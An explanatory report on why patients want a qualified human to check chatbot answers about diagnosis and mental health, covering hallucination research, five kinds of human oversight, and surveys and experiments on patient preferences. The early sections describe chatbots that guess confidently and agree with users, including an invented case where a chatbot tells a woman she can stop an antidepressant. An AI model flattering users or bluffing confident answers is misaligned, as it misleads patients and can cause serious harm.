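# Why people want a human to check chatbot answers about diagnosis and mental health

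## What it means for a human to validate a chatbot's answer

The chatbots people now consult about their health, such as ChatGPT, are conversational programs that run on large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text how to produce more of it. *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026) cites a March 2026 poll in which 32 percent of adults had used AI for health information within the past year. Patients still tend to want a trained person to make the diagnosis, however. Human validation means that a qualified person examines the AI's answer and confirms, corrects or rejects it. Hospitals, companies and regulators use that phrase and related ones, such as "human in the loop" and "human oversight", for at least five different arrangements, and one arrangement can miss an error that another would catch.

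### How a chatbot arrives at an answer

A language model is trained in two stages. In pretraining, an automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts the text of a huge collection of documents well. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant, partly by having people rate its answers and rewarding the kind they rate highly. When someone asks about a rash, the model writes its reply fragment by fragment, each one a likely continuation of everything before it. Some chatbots also search the web while answering. The prose is fluent whether or not the content is true, so a reader learns little about an answer's accuracy from how well it reads.

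A plausible falsehood from a language model is called a "hallucination". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace hallucinations to ordinary statistics. They compare producing a valid statement with judging whether a given statement is valid. A pretrained model can be used as a judge by sorting statements according to the probability it assigns to them. They prove that the model's rate of generating errors is at least 2 × (its error rate as a judge) − |V|/|E| − δ, where |V|/|E| is the ratio of valid to erroneous statements and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. Both subtracted terms are small in the cases that matter. For facts that follow no pattern, such as strangers' birthdays, this means that if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the pretrained model should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. Most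 everyday medicine does follow patterns and is repeated often in textbooks, but an unusual interaction between two drugs is probably more like a birthday, a fact the model can't infer from a pattern and has rarely seen.

Post-training reduces these errors, but some survive, and Kalai and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the tests developers optimise for. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Human raters also encourage guessing. They often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), and *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) adds that they prefer answers that agree with them. A tendency to agree is a problem in a chatbot advising someone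 who is already inclined to stop a medicine. The same work also cites evidence that larger models have usable internal signals of their own uncertainty, so part of the problem may be getting them to express it in their replies.

An answer can also mislead even when every sentence in it is true. Naheed Ali, a physician whom Tanatarova interviewed, imagined someone who is tired all the time and asks which supplements help. The chatbot will probably list iron, B12 and vitamin D, but it may not mention thyroid problems, sleep apnoea or depression.

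### Why the patient usually cannot check it alone

To judge whether a chatbot is right that "this looks like dry skin," a person needs roughly the knowledge they would have needed to answer the question themselves. Economists call services like this credence goods. *How Social Preferences Shape Incentives in (Experimental) Markets for Credence Goods* defines a market for them as one in which the seller can identify what the customer needs and the customer cannot. Often the customer also cannot verify what they received. For example, a person who takes antibiotics for a viral cold recovers and never finds out that the pills did nothing.

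Experience does not reliably teach patients to judge clinical quality. Khan (2026), in *Evidence on information, access frictions, and experience in public healthcare use*, studied rural Bangladesh, where informal medicine sellers often recommend excessive or inappropriate treatment. Households rated their satisfaction with those sellers at 5.92 out of 7, compared with 6.06 for licensed practitioners. Price and proximity surely explain some of that satisfaction, but the gap would presumably have been wider if patients could see the difference in clinical quality.

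In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had four physicians grade 150 AI answers to real patients' questions, then showed a selection to lay readers alongside answers from doctors. Readers guessed the source correctly about half the time, roughly the rate expected by chance, and were as confident when wrong as when right. They rated the low-accuracy AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers. The model is long out of date, so its error rate can't be applied to current chatbots, but there is less reason to think readers have become better at noticing errors.

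Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, found people somewhat more capable. They asked 115 participants to judge 15 chatbot answers, five of them wrong. Most participants rejected the wrong answer about a rash, but 21.7 percent accepted it, and 35.7 percent accepted a wrong answer about a headache with disturbed vision. In addition, 18.3 percent rejected one of the correct rash answers. The researchers judged the accuracy of the answers themselves, without a clinician, so the percentages are rough. People evidently have some ability to spot bad advice, but it is too inconsistent to rely on for a single question about their own body.

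A doctor's answer is also a credence good. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, point out that patients probably cannot evaluate the performance of either doctors or AI, and that their trust in clinicians depends more on empathy and communication than on competence. Validation delegates the judgment to someone trained to make it, while the patient remains as unable to judge as before. The value of the check therefore depends heavily on what that person sees and when.

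### Two cases, and what makes a question high-stakes

Two invented cases will help.

In the rash case, a man has had an itchy patch on his forearm for a week. He uploads a photograph to a chatbot and asks what the rash is. It could be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies, the three possibilities that Bracic and colleagues put to their survey respondents. The chatbot answers that it is dry skin and suggests a moisturiser. In fact he has scabies, an infestation of mites that spreads through skin contact.

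In the medicine case, a woman who has taken an antidepressant for eight months feels better and dislikes the side effects. At one in the morning she asks a chatbot whether she can stop taking it, and it replies that she can, since she feels well. But stopping abruptly can cause withdrawal symptoms within days, and depression may return weeks or months later.

A question is high-stakes when a wrong answer can cause serious or irreversible harm. Urgency and the delay before an error shows also matter because they determine how much chance anyone has to step in. In the rash case, the stakes are fairly low. Scabies is unpleasant but treatable, waiting a day does little harm, and it will be obvious within a few weeks that the moisturiser hasn't worked, though his family may have caught it by then. The stakes are low only because the rash is scabies. If the photograph had shown a melanoma, the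 same reassuring answer could have led to his death, and he might not have learned of the mistake for a year. Nobody yet knows which condition it is when deciding how carefully to check an answer, so that decision has to account for the most serious condition the answer could have missed.

The medicine case is worse in every respect. A relapse can be severe, and a suicide during one is irreversible. She can act on the advice within a minute of reading it. She may also be slow to recognize the error, because she may mistake withdrawal for a virus or a relapse for bad luck. In Tanatarova's article, Ali advises people never to use AI to change, stop or double a medicine without speaking to a pharmacist or doctor. The article also reports that a Seattle family filed a wrongful-death lawsuit against OpenAI in October 2026, after a woman with epilepsy tapered off her medication and died. The family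 alleges that the AI gave her dangerous and inaccurate advice.

Denecke and Gabarron class chest pain and a small child's high fever as time-critical. In such cases, a wrong answer does more harm than it would in less urgent ones, and so does waiting for someone to check it.

### Five arrangements that go by the name of validation

In the strictest arrangement, a clinician reviews the answer before the patient sees it. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) describes a version of AMIE, Google's research system for medical conversation, that interviews the patient but must withhold any individual diagnosis or treatment plan. A primary care physician then reviews the case, edits the proposed advice and authorises its release. This can stop any error the physician recognises before it affects the patient, but it works less well when the record is missing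 information. For example, a clinician who sees only a photograph of a forearm might also think of dry skin, unless they think to ask whether anyone else at home is itching. Reviewers can also approve answers without checking them carefully. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, note that light editing may mean the draft was accurate or the reviewer was inattentive.

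In the medicine case, almost any clinician would strike out the chatbot's reply, but it is hard to find a clinician at one in the morning. If the answer comes at nine, she may already have asked a different chatbot. Poursoltan and colleagues acknowledge that checking every message before it is sent may be infeasible for systems that talk with patients, because no member of the clinical team is present in each conversation.

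When review happens afterwards, the AI acts first and staff examine some or all of its actions later. Utah plans to move from review beforehand to review afterwards in its pilot with the company Doctronic. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes the pilot, which lets an AI system renew existing prescriptions for 192 drugs, including some for depression. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), physicians check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy, then check every decision for the next 1,000 patients after the fact. The pilot was still in its first phase when its first five months of results came out, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

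Later review is good at finding patterns, such as a drug the system keeps handling badly. It helps the individual only if, in the terms of Poursoltan and colleagues, staff detect the error while they can still correct it. For the rash, a review the next day is nearly as good as one beforehand. For the medicine, a phone call the next morning would probably come in time, since much of the danger builds over days and weeks, but a monthly audit probably would not. If she had also written that she wanted to die, the next morning could be too late. The reviewer must also be able to reach her. Doctronic's ordinary chat service, unlike its prescription renewals, is anonymous by default, and a reviewer who finds a bad answer in an anonymous conversation can't warn the person who received it, but can help protect later users.

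Override is the power to stop or undo an AI's output. Unlike review, it can exist without ever being used. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), which concerns diagnostic AI in sub-Saharan Africa, makes deployment conditional on a patient or clinician being able to keep the output from taking clinical effect until a human has reviewed it. Override helps only if somebody notices the problem. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) say that the overseer needs both the understanding to recognise a problem and the control to act on it. They warn that people without real control are made responsible for preventing harm they have no means to prevent. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, identifies another weakness, automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough scrutiny.

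If the man with the rash had gone to a clinic that used AI, the clinician could have looked at his arm, disagreed with the software and treated him for scabies. At home, only the man himself can override the chatbot, and he asked it because he didn't know the answer. In the medicine case, a pharmacist can hold back a prescription that looks wrong, but nobody can overrule a patient's decision not to take the pills.

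Transfer, or escalation, means that the chatbot hands the conversation to a human when some condition is met. Under the Utah agreement, the patient can ask for a physician at any point, a pharmacist can refer any renewal, and the system automatically refers cases when it detects conflicting information or too much clinical complexity. The company Hippocratic AI designs its agents to hand over to nurses and restricts them to low-risk tasks that don't involve diagnosis, according to *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026). Transfer works for dangers that someone foresaw, but it misses confident mistakes, because a system that has confidently classified scabies as dry skin would not refer the case.

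Transfer to a person is therefore a poor safeguard in the case of the rash, but it could be a good one in the case of the medicine. A developer can write a rule that sends every question about stopping a psychiatric drug to a person, whatever the model would have answered. The rule works only if someone is available at any hour, and Gaube and colleagues add that whoever takes over must understand the situation well enough to do so safely. A nurse who receives the call without the transcript doesn't know what was said in the chat.

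An institution that approves a whole system does not check its individual answers. Bracic and colleagues distinguish three levels of approval. The US Food and Drug Administration ensures that the system meets a baseline of functioning, a national body outside government can help establish that it is clinically applicable, and a local hospital can find out whether it works on its own patients. One way for the hospital to do this is what Poursoltan and colleagues call silent deployment, in which the system runs in the background and staff compare its output with what happened, without using it for care. Such testing exposes faults that no single case would reveal, such as lower accuracy on darker skin. Tanatarova reports a Northwestern Medicine study of ten apps that analyse photographs for skin cancer; none met the benchmarks for identifying worrying lesions.

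An institution could likewise put hundreds of versions of the antidepressant question to a chatbot and adopt it only once the replies were safe. That testing would not establish whether tonight's reply to this woman is right, and the results can become outdated. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* notes that performance can shift as patients and clinical practice change, even if the model doesn't. Patients may also mistake something weaker for approval. For example, Utah's agreement with Doctronic states that it grants only regulatory relief and is not a state endorsement.

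A health service can combine these arrangements, and *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* proposes matching them to the risk: an audit afterwards may be enough for administrative tasks, while decisions about diagnosis and treatment need stronger checks in advance and a clear route for escalation. Both invented questions involve diagnosis or treatment. The man with the rash could wait until morning for a clinician to check his answer, but the woman needs a clinician on duty at night, or at least a chatbot that tells her to keep taking the medicine until she has spoken to one.

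## How strongly people want a human check, and for which tasks

Most Americans will accept AI in their medical care if a person does the final review, but they become more reluctant as the task gets closer to diagnosis. The most detailed evidence comes from a survey by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports the answers of 3,488 US adults surveyed from 22 to 28 June 2026. For each of eight tasks, respondents could accept AI working alone, accept it with a final human review, or reject its use.

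### What people would let AI do

Translating for patients was the most popular use of AI. Fifty-two percent would accept it if a human did the final review, another 26 percent would let AI translate alone, and 12 percent wanted no AI involved. Deciding insurance claims was the least popular use, with 5 percent willing to let AI do it alone and 46 percent wanting no AI involved. Even for translation and scheduling, more people chose human review than AI alone, so the wish for a human check isn't limited to dangerous tasks.

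About half or more would accept AI analysing scans and explaining lab results if a human reviewed the results. Fewer were open to using AI for diagnosis, and support for AI diagnosing on its own was about as weak as support for AI deciding claims on its own. Pew also found that 60 percent of people would be uncomfortable if their own doctor used AI for things like diagnoses and treatments, while 30 percent would be comfortable.

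Accounts of the survey differ on whether a human check makes AI diagnosis acceptable. Heath (2026), in *Patients want a human in the loop for AI healthcare tools*, writes that respondents weren't comfortable with AI diagnosing even with a human involved. Pasquini's web summary of the survey (2026) describes Americans as open to AI for tasks from scheduling to diagnoses, generally with human review. Heath may have had the 60 percent in mind, but the question behind that figure doesn't specify whether the doctor checks the AI's work, and some people probably pictured a doctor who simply reads out the AI's answer.

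In a November 2026 Gallup poll, over half of US adults were comfortable with AI making diagnosis and treatment decisions if a clinician could review and override them (Vaidya, 2026, *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight*). That is far more than Pew's 30 percent, even though Gallup asked about giving AI more power. The polls differ in other ways, and nobody asked the same people both questions, but Gallup's mention of clinician review probably explains much of the gap.

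The check that Gallup's respondents accepted is weaker than it may sound. A power to override can go unused, whereas Pew's "final review" means that someone does look. Gallup's respondents may well have imagined a doctor reading every case, so a hospital that cited the poll to support a rarely used override button would be overstating what they accepted.

Clinicians underestimate how open patients are to AI. Yesil (2026), in *Patients Trust AI More Than Doctors Expect*, reports that 36 percent of primary care clinicians think their patients are comfortable with AI-driven decisions, 20 percentage points below the patients' own figure. That would put patients at about 56 percent, in line with Gallup's "over half". The gap is meaningful only if both groups had the override in mind, since a clinician asked about AI decisions in general might reasonably guess low. Yesil worries that health systems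 will delay useful tools because they misread their patients. Yesil also reports that 89 percent of providers had used AI in the past year but only 20 percent had received formal training in it, which may matter to patients who rely on a clinician's review.

Other polls show roughly the same split between tasks people accept AI for and tasks they want a human to do. EMARKETER's *Consumer trust in AI healthcare slips as familiarity proves key* cites a Sacred Heart University survey in which 41 percent would be comfortable with AI sending personalised health reminders, 24.7 percent with AI diagnosing conditions and 12.7 percent with AI in surgical procedures. Verasight's *Where people draw the line on AI in healthcare* (2026) is the closest to the case of the woman who wants to stop her antidepressant. It reports a poll of 1,000 adults in which 62.9 percent would trust only a human provider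 to adjust their medicines. Majorities also wanted only humans to provide emotional support and to decide whether a medicine is necessary.

The danger of a medical error explains only part of this pattern. A mistranslated dose can kill someone, yet a quarter of Americans would let AI translate unsupervised. People were most resistant to AI deciding insurance claims, even though a wrongly refused claim, which can delay care, isn't a clinical mistake in the ordinary sense. People seem to react both to how badly the AI could go wrong and to whether it is deciding something about them.

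People's wish to be told when AI is used follows a similar order. In Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (2026), 56 percent wanted to be told if AI scheduled their appointments, 64 percent if it ordered prescription refills, 80 percent if it explained lab results, and 81 percent if it made a diagnosis. In Pew's detailed results (2026), 54 percent thought they had little or no say over whether their provider uses AI.

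### What a clinician is worth in a choice experiment

A choice experiment can measure how strongly people want a human check by making them give something up for it, which a poll usually doesn't do. Bracic and colleagues, whose rash scenario was the basis for the first invented case, ran one with 3,000 US adults between December 2024 and January 2025. Each respondent imagined going to a medical facility where a booth photographs the rash and an AI gives an initial diagnosis. They then chose between two versions of the visit, shown side by side. Each person did this six times, which gave the researchers 36,000 visits to analyse.

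The visits varied at random in six features: how well the AI performed compared with doctors, whether a clinician was present, what the patient knew about the data used to train the AI, and whether the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the Mayo Clinic (a well-known American medical centre) and the local hospital had each approved it. For example, one visit might offer a clinician and an AI no better than a general practitioner, while the other might offer no clinician but an AI that outperforms specialists.

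The result for each feature is its average marginal component effect, or AMCE. This is the average change in the probability that people choose a visit when that one feature changes. For the clinician it is

AMCE = P(chosen, given a clinician) − P(chosen, given no clinician),

where both probabilities are averages over all the combinations of the other features, in both visits. Random assignment means that visits with a clinician were no better in other respects than visits without one, so the difference reflects the clinician.

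Including a clinician raised the probability that people chose a visit by 18.4 percentage points (AMCE 0.184). Since people had to choose exactly one visit from each pair, the average probability was one half, so they chose about 59 percent of visits with a clinician and 41 percent of visits without. These figures include pairs where both visits or neither had a clinician, and where the clinician therefore couldn't affect the choice. For pairs where only one visit had a clinician, the AMCE implies that people chose that visit about 68 percent of the time, which is a strong preference but not a universal one.

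| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Change in probability of choosing it (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician present | No clinician | +18.4 |
| AI about as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | +19.1 |
| AI about as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +24.8 |
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +32.5 |
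| FDA approval | No FDA approval | +11.1 |
| Mayo Clinic certification | No Mayo Clinic certification | +11.1 |
| Local hospital certification | No local certification | +7.8 |
| AI trained on representative US data | No information about the data | +11.9 |
| AI trained on disproportionately white, male and wealthy people | No information about the data | No significant change |

These figures are percentage points. A rise from 41 to 59 percent is 18 points, which makes people about 45 percent more likely to choose the visit.

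Adding the effects shows roughly how people would trade one feature for another. Compared with a visit with no clinician and an AI worse than a general practitioner, adding a clinician and raising the AI to the general practitioner's level gains 18.4 + 19.1 = 37.5 points. Using an AI better than a specialist, still without a clinician, gains 32.5. This suggests people would slightly prefer the clinician with the AI that matches a general practitioner. Approval from the FDA and the Mayo Clinic together adds 22.2 points, more than the clinician's 18.4, although either approval alone adds less than the clinician.

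These sums assume that each feature is worth the same whatever accompanies it, which may well be false. Someone already reassured by the FDA might gain little from a second certificate, so the pair might be worth less than 22.2 points. A clinician might also matter less beside an AI that outperforms specialists, and more beside a poor one. Bracic and colleagues say that their design can't evaluate combinations of approvals. The five-point lead for the clinician with the ordinary AI is also small, and an interaction could erase it.

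The researchers conclude that the AI's performance mattered more than anything else. That holds across the range they offered, which starts with an AI worse than a general practitioner, but few clinics would knowingly install one. Improving an AI from as good as a general practitioner to better than a specialist adds 13.4 points (32.5 − 19.1), less than adding a clinician does. So in most realistic choices between a better AI and a human in the room, the human probably matters more than the researchers' conclusion suggests.

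Bracic and colleagues, though, represented oversight by varying whether a clinician was present during the visit described to respondents. A clinician who is present could check the AI's diagnosis, but could also examine the arm, ask about itching at home, or be someone to talk to. When respondents explained their first choice, 22.7 percent mentioned the clinician, 25.7 percent mentioned the AI's performance, and a smaller group mentioned ease or comfort. The 18.4 points therefore reflect everything people expected from having a clinician there. A doctor who approves the answer from another building, as in the AMIE system, might be worth quite a bit less to them.

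All the visits in the experiment cost the same, and none involved a longer wait. In practice, clinicians are expensive and often busy, so the experiment shows what people want when a clinician's check adds no cost or delay. Bracic and colleagues point out that if patients insist on a clinician, AI can do less for places that don't have enough of them.

### A less informed doctor or a better informed chatbot

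Every visit in the choice experiment used AI, so nobody had to choose between a human and a machine. In *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality*, Donner, Knauer and colleagues (2025) offered that choice to 36 patients awaiting hip replacements at the Charité hospital in Berlin in 2024. The study took place during the consultation in which a doctor explains the operation and its risks so that the patient can consent to it. Twelve patients asked a doctor their questions in the usual way. For another 12, the doctor typed the questions into ChatGPT and read out its answers. For the last 12, the doctor did the same with a version of ChatGPT that drew on the hospital's own information document.

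The researchers asked all of them to choose between a doctor with lower-quality information and an AI with significantly better information but no contact with a doctor. On average, every group preferred the doctor, though not by much, with averages from 0.58 to 2.33 on a scale where 1 means a slight preference for the doctor and 2 a moderate one. The same patients nonetheless agreed firmly that a human doctor's involvement was essential, with averages between 5.5 and 6.65 out of 7.

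Using the chatbot hardly changed the patients' minds, even though the doctors had to correct wrong or invented material in 20 of its 91 answers. Patients in the group with the hospital's document had the weakest preference for the doctor, but this probably reflects who happened to be in each group rather than the effect of a better chatbot. The researchers filled the groups one after another instead of assigning patients at random, and this group's preference was already weaker before the consultation began (0.83, compared with 1.83 in the group with ordinary ChatGPT).

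In Berlin, patients preferred a human even when the machine knew more. Performance counted most in the American experiment, but by the sums above, Americans would also lean slightly towards a clinician with an ordinary AI over a superb AI alone. They would prefer the AI alone if the clinician's AI were poor enough. A clinician with an AI worse than a general practitioner is worth 18.4 points, compared with 24.8 for a specialist-level AI alone. People's preference for a human therefore depends heavily on how much accuracy they think they are giving up. The Berlin patients heard only that the doctor's information would be of lower quality, so many may have pictured a surgeon forgetting a detail about crutches rather than getting the operation wrong.

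The situations also differed. Someone with a rash needs a diagnosis and perhaps a cream, while someone facing a hip replacement may want to meet a member of the surgical team, however good the written information is. The Berlin patients also answered during a consultation with a doctor, when it might feel rude to prefer the machine, while the Americans answered online. And 36 patients at one hospital are too few to support firm conclusions. The American experiment is the better guide to how people weigh accuracy against having a clinician involved. The Berlin study mainly adds a reason to doubt that people would make the same trade-off before surgery.

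### Whether the preference is changing

Openness to AI in care has fallen in at least one series of polls. Ohio State Wexner Medical Center (2026) found that 42 percent of adults were open to AI as part of their care in January 2026, down from 52 percent in 2024. The share who thought AI could make some health processes more efficient fell from 64 to 55 percent. The 2026 poll had 1,007 respondents and a margin of error of 3.5 points. If the earlier poll was about the same size, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than five points, so the ten-point drop in openness is probably real. Ravi Tripathi, the centre's chief health informatics officer, attributes the drop to the disappointment that usually follows hype about a new technology, and expects openness to recover within two to five years.

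Pew's figures have changed less. In its 2022 survey of 11,004 adults, 60 percent were uncomfortable with their provider relying on AI and 39 percent were comfortable, as IT-Online reported. In 2026, 60 percent were again uncomfortable, but only 30 percent were comfortable. Some of that nine-point drop may come from people who would previously have said "comfortable" choosing "not sure", as 10 percent of respondents did in 2026. The 2022 answers add up to 99 percent, which leaves almost no room for such a group. Expectations about patients' health also barely changed. In 2022, 38 percent expected AI to improve outcomes and 33 percent expected it to worsen them, according to Healthcare Dive; the 2026 figures were 37 and 36 percent.

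Vaidya, however, describes Gallup's respondents as becoming *more* comfortable with AI making clinical decisions. Both could be true, since people may be becoming less open to AI in general but more comfortable with AI supervised by a doctor.

The clearest change is among young people. Healthcare Dive noted in 2022 that they were among the most open to their providers using AI. By 2026, Yam and colleagues found that 45 percent of adults under 30 expected AI to make patients' health worse, up from 29 percent. Among adults 65 and over, 42 percent expected it to make patients' health better, up eight points. These shifts give reason to doubt that demand for a human check will fade as a generation raised on chatbots grows older. Wolters Kluwer's *AI in clinical settings is creating both alignment and tension* instead found patients over 55 less comfortable than younger ones, but the company sells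 clinical software, and the uses described in its survey include answering emails and writing up notes.

### Who is more open, and who is less

Acceptance of AI in health care varies widely with income. In Pew's survey, 86 percent of upper-income adults would accept AI handling prescription refills, with or without human review, compared with 59 percent of lower-income adults. Even the option of a human check, then, didn't reassure many lower-income adults. They were also less likely to expect AI to improve patients' health (25 percent, compared with 55 percent of upper-income adults), though they are among the people AI is supposed to help most, by making care cheaper and easier to reach.

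Acceptance of AI also increases with education. In a Stanford-led survey described in *Your doctor may already be using AI* (Handler, Nair and colleagues, 2026), 46.3 percent of college graduates favoured doctors using AI for second opinions, compared with 14.6 percent of people without a high school diploma. Among people who had already used AI for healthcare, 36.6 percent trusted it a lot or a great deal to interpret lab or imaging results, compared with 10.4 percent of everyone else. The survey can't show whether using AI creates trust or whether people who trust AI are more likely to use it, and graduates were also more likely to have used it. Political affiliation, insurance status and overall health made no significant difference.

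Handler and colleagues also found that nearly a third of respondents were neutral about their provider using AI, and that 44 percent were neutral about its use for second opinions. A poll that reports only how many people are comfortable or uncomfortable makes opinion look more settled than it is. People without a firm view could be swayed by one good or bad experience.

In the Pew survey, 24 percent of women were comfortable, compared with 36 percent of men (Pasquini 2026, *Appendix*). Women in the choice experiment also trusted visits involving AI less overall, but a clinician's presence affected women's and men's choices about equally. A group can therefore distrust AI more without placing more value on a human check.

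Differences by ethnicity don't follow a single pattern. Asian adults were the most open, with 65 percent willing to accept some role for AI in insurance decisions, compared with 45 percent of Hispanic, 40 percent of White and 39 percent of Black adults. Pew Research Center's Asian sample represents English speakers only. White and Black adults were about equally comfortable with their doctor using AI for diagnosis and treatment, at 31 and 30 percent. But 86 percent of White adults wanted to be told if AI was making a diagnosis, compared with 64 percent of Black adults, according to Pew. Pessimism has also grown faster in some groups. Since 2022, the share expecting AI to worsen health outcomes has risen by 11 points among Hispanic adults and 12 among Black adults.

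Evidence from outside the United States is much more limited. The Berlin study is consistent with the American polls, but it can't show how common the preference is in Germany, let alone in countries where the nearest clinic may be a day's journey away. Americans who ask for a doctor's review usually have a particular doctor in mind. Where no doctor is available, people might accept AI alone more readily, or they might distrust it as second-rate care for the poor.

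### A doctor's AI and a chatbot at home

Most of these polls concern AI that a doctor or hospital uses, not a chatbot on someone's phone. Demand for a human check could be stronger for a chatbot, because no clinician is involved unless the person finds one. It could also be weaker, because the person chose to ask and can ignore the reply, while AI that a doctor relies on may shape treatment without the patient knowing.

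In the survey by Handler and colleagues, 88.4 percent thought a provider would do more than a chatbot to help them make sense of their care plan. This measures whether people think a provider is better than a chatbot, and someone could agree and still be happy to use a chatbot. A quarter of Americans say they use chatbots to diagnose symptoms, according to Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026), and nearly all who use them for health find the information at least somewhat useful. In the Ohio State poll, 51 percent had used AI to make an important health decision without consulting a professional.

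A man with an itchy rash could be uncomfortable with his doctor using AI and still upload a photo of the rash to a chatbot, because he is using the chatbot to decide whether to see the doctor at all. Pew's 60 percent therefore doesn't measure how many people would refuse a chatbot's opinion about a rash.

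## Why people want a doctor behind a diagnosis

Many people would rather get medical advice from a doctor than from a chatbot, even when the wording is identical. Researchers have proposed several reasons. People may doubt the AI's accuracy, fear that it will overlook their particular circumstances, or think they understand how doctors reason. They may also want someone to be accountable for the decision, or expect more than advice from a consultation. What a human check has to include depends on the patient's reason. A doctor's approval of the chatbot's answer could settle doubts about accuracy, but it wouldn't replace an examination for a patient who wanted one.

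### The same advice under different names

Source-label experiments test whether people rate advice differently depending on who they think wrote it. Researchers show everyone the same text, vary only the stated author, and compare the ratings. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) reports two such experiments, the first with 1,050 people of about 60 nationalities and the second with 1,230 people representative of the UK population. Participants read four short exchanges from a digital health platform, about quitting smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. ChatGPT had drafted every reply and a physician had edited it, but the researchers told a third of the participants that a doctor had written the replies, a third that an AI had, and a third that the two had worked together.

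Participants found the advice more reliable and more empathetic when they thought it came from a doctor alone. In the first study, the difference in reliability between the doctor's label and the AI label was d = 0.28, where

d = (mean rating under the doctor's label − mean rating under the AI label) / standard deviation of the ratings.

The effect is small. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random reader from the doctor group gives a higher rating than a random reader from the AI group about 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the label made no difference. The label didn't change how easy people found the advice to understand, so they didn't rate the AI advice lower on everything. In the second study, people were less willing to follow the advice if they thought AI had contributed to it.

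In the second study, the joint label described a chatbot whose replies a licensed doctor had revised and supplemented. Participants rated this advice no better than advice labeled as the chatbot's alone. That weakens the case for human validation, because the label described something much like a doctor reviewing an answer before the patient sees it. Yet over half of Gallup's respondents were comfortable with AI decisions that a clinician could override. The results may differ because Gallup's question made people think about oversight, whereas each of Reis's participants saw only one label and may have mostly noticed the mention of a chatbot.

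At the end of the second study, participants could save a link to the platform that had supposedly produced the advice. When the advice was attributed to a doctor, 19.3 percent saved the link, compared with 18.5 percent for an AI and 22.9 percent for a doctor and an AI together. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. Saving a link involves no commitment, so it is better evidence of curiosity than of trust.

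Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, varied both who wrote a reply and who was named as its author. In late 2023, 1,455 members of a patient panel at Duke University's health system rated replies to three invented messages: a refill request, a question about a side effect, and a question about a scan that might show cancer. Physicians wrote some of the replies, and an OpenAI model, GPT-3.5, generated the rest. Some replies came with a note attributing them to the clinician or to AI, sometimes falsely, and others had no note.

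The preference for a doctor evidently doesn't come from doctors writing better messages. On a five-point scale, the panel's satisfaction was 0.30 points higher for the AI's text, which was longer and more detailed, than for the physicians' text. Satisfaction was also 0.13 points higher when the note named the clinician than when it named AI. The researchers found no sign that the two effects depended on each other, so they should roughly add up. An AI reply labelled as AI would then score about 0.17 points above a doctor's reply labelled as a doctor's (0.30 − 0.13). In a review by Richter, Buszello and colleagues (2026), *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, raters judged AI replies more empathetic than physicians' in five of six direct comparisons.

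Cavalier and colleagues expected the AI label to put people off more when the message was about possible cancer than when it was about a refill, but they found no difference. The polls do show one, so the sample may have been too small to detect it. Or people may draw these distinctions when they decide what AI should be allowed to do, but forget them when they read a sensible message. The panel members were mostly older and well educated, and the result applies only to good messages, because physicians had checked the AI's replies for accuracy.

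Later experiments support the same conclusion, though their designs differ from Reis's. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, people found advice more credible when it was labeled as coming from a human nurse, but it mattered more whether the advice matched their intuitions, particularly when the risk was high. This is worrying for the woman who wants to stop her antidepressant, because advice to keep taking it although she feels well is counterintuitive, and she might discount it whoever gives it.

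### Doubts about accuracy

The simplest explanation is that people expect the doctor to be right more often. If that were the only reason, the preference for a doctor should disappear once people learn that the AI is at least as accurate.

*Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019) found that people were less likely to use healthcare from an automated provider and would pay less for it. But *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider* (Pezzo and Beckstead, 2020) reanalysed the data and found that people preferred the human only when the two providers had equally good records. When people knew that the AI outperformed the human, they clearly preferred the AI.

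Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) agreed in their reply, *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision*, that performance can outweigh the resistance. A decision is compensatory if a strength in one attribute can make up for a weakness in another, as when someone accepts a longer drive to a better hospital. On this view, being a machine counts against a provider just as distance counts against a hospital. The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, since both accept that people choose the human when the records are equal but can choose an AI whose record is sufficiently better. Doubt about the AI's accuracy can't easily explain why people prefer a human with the same record, unless they don't believe the record.

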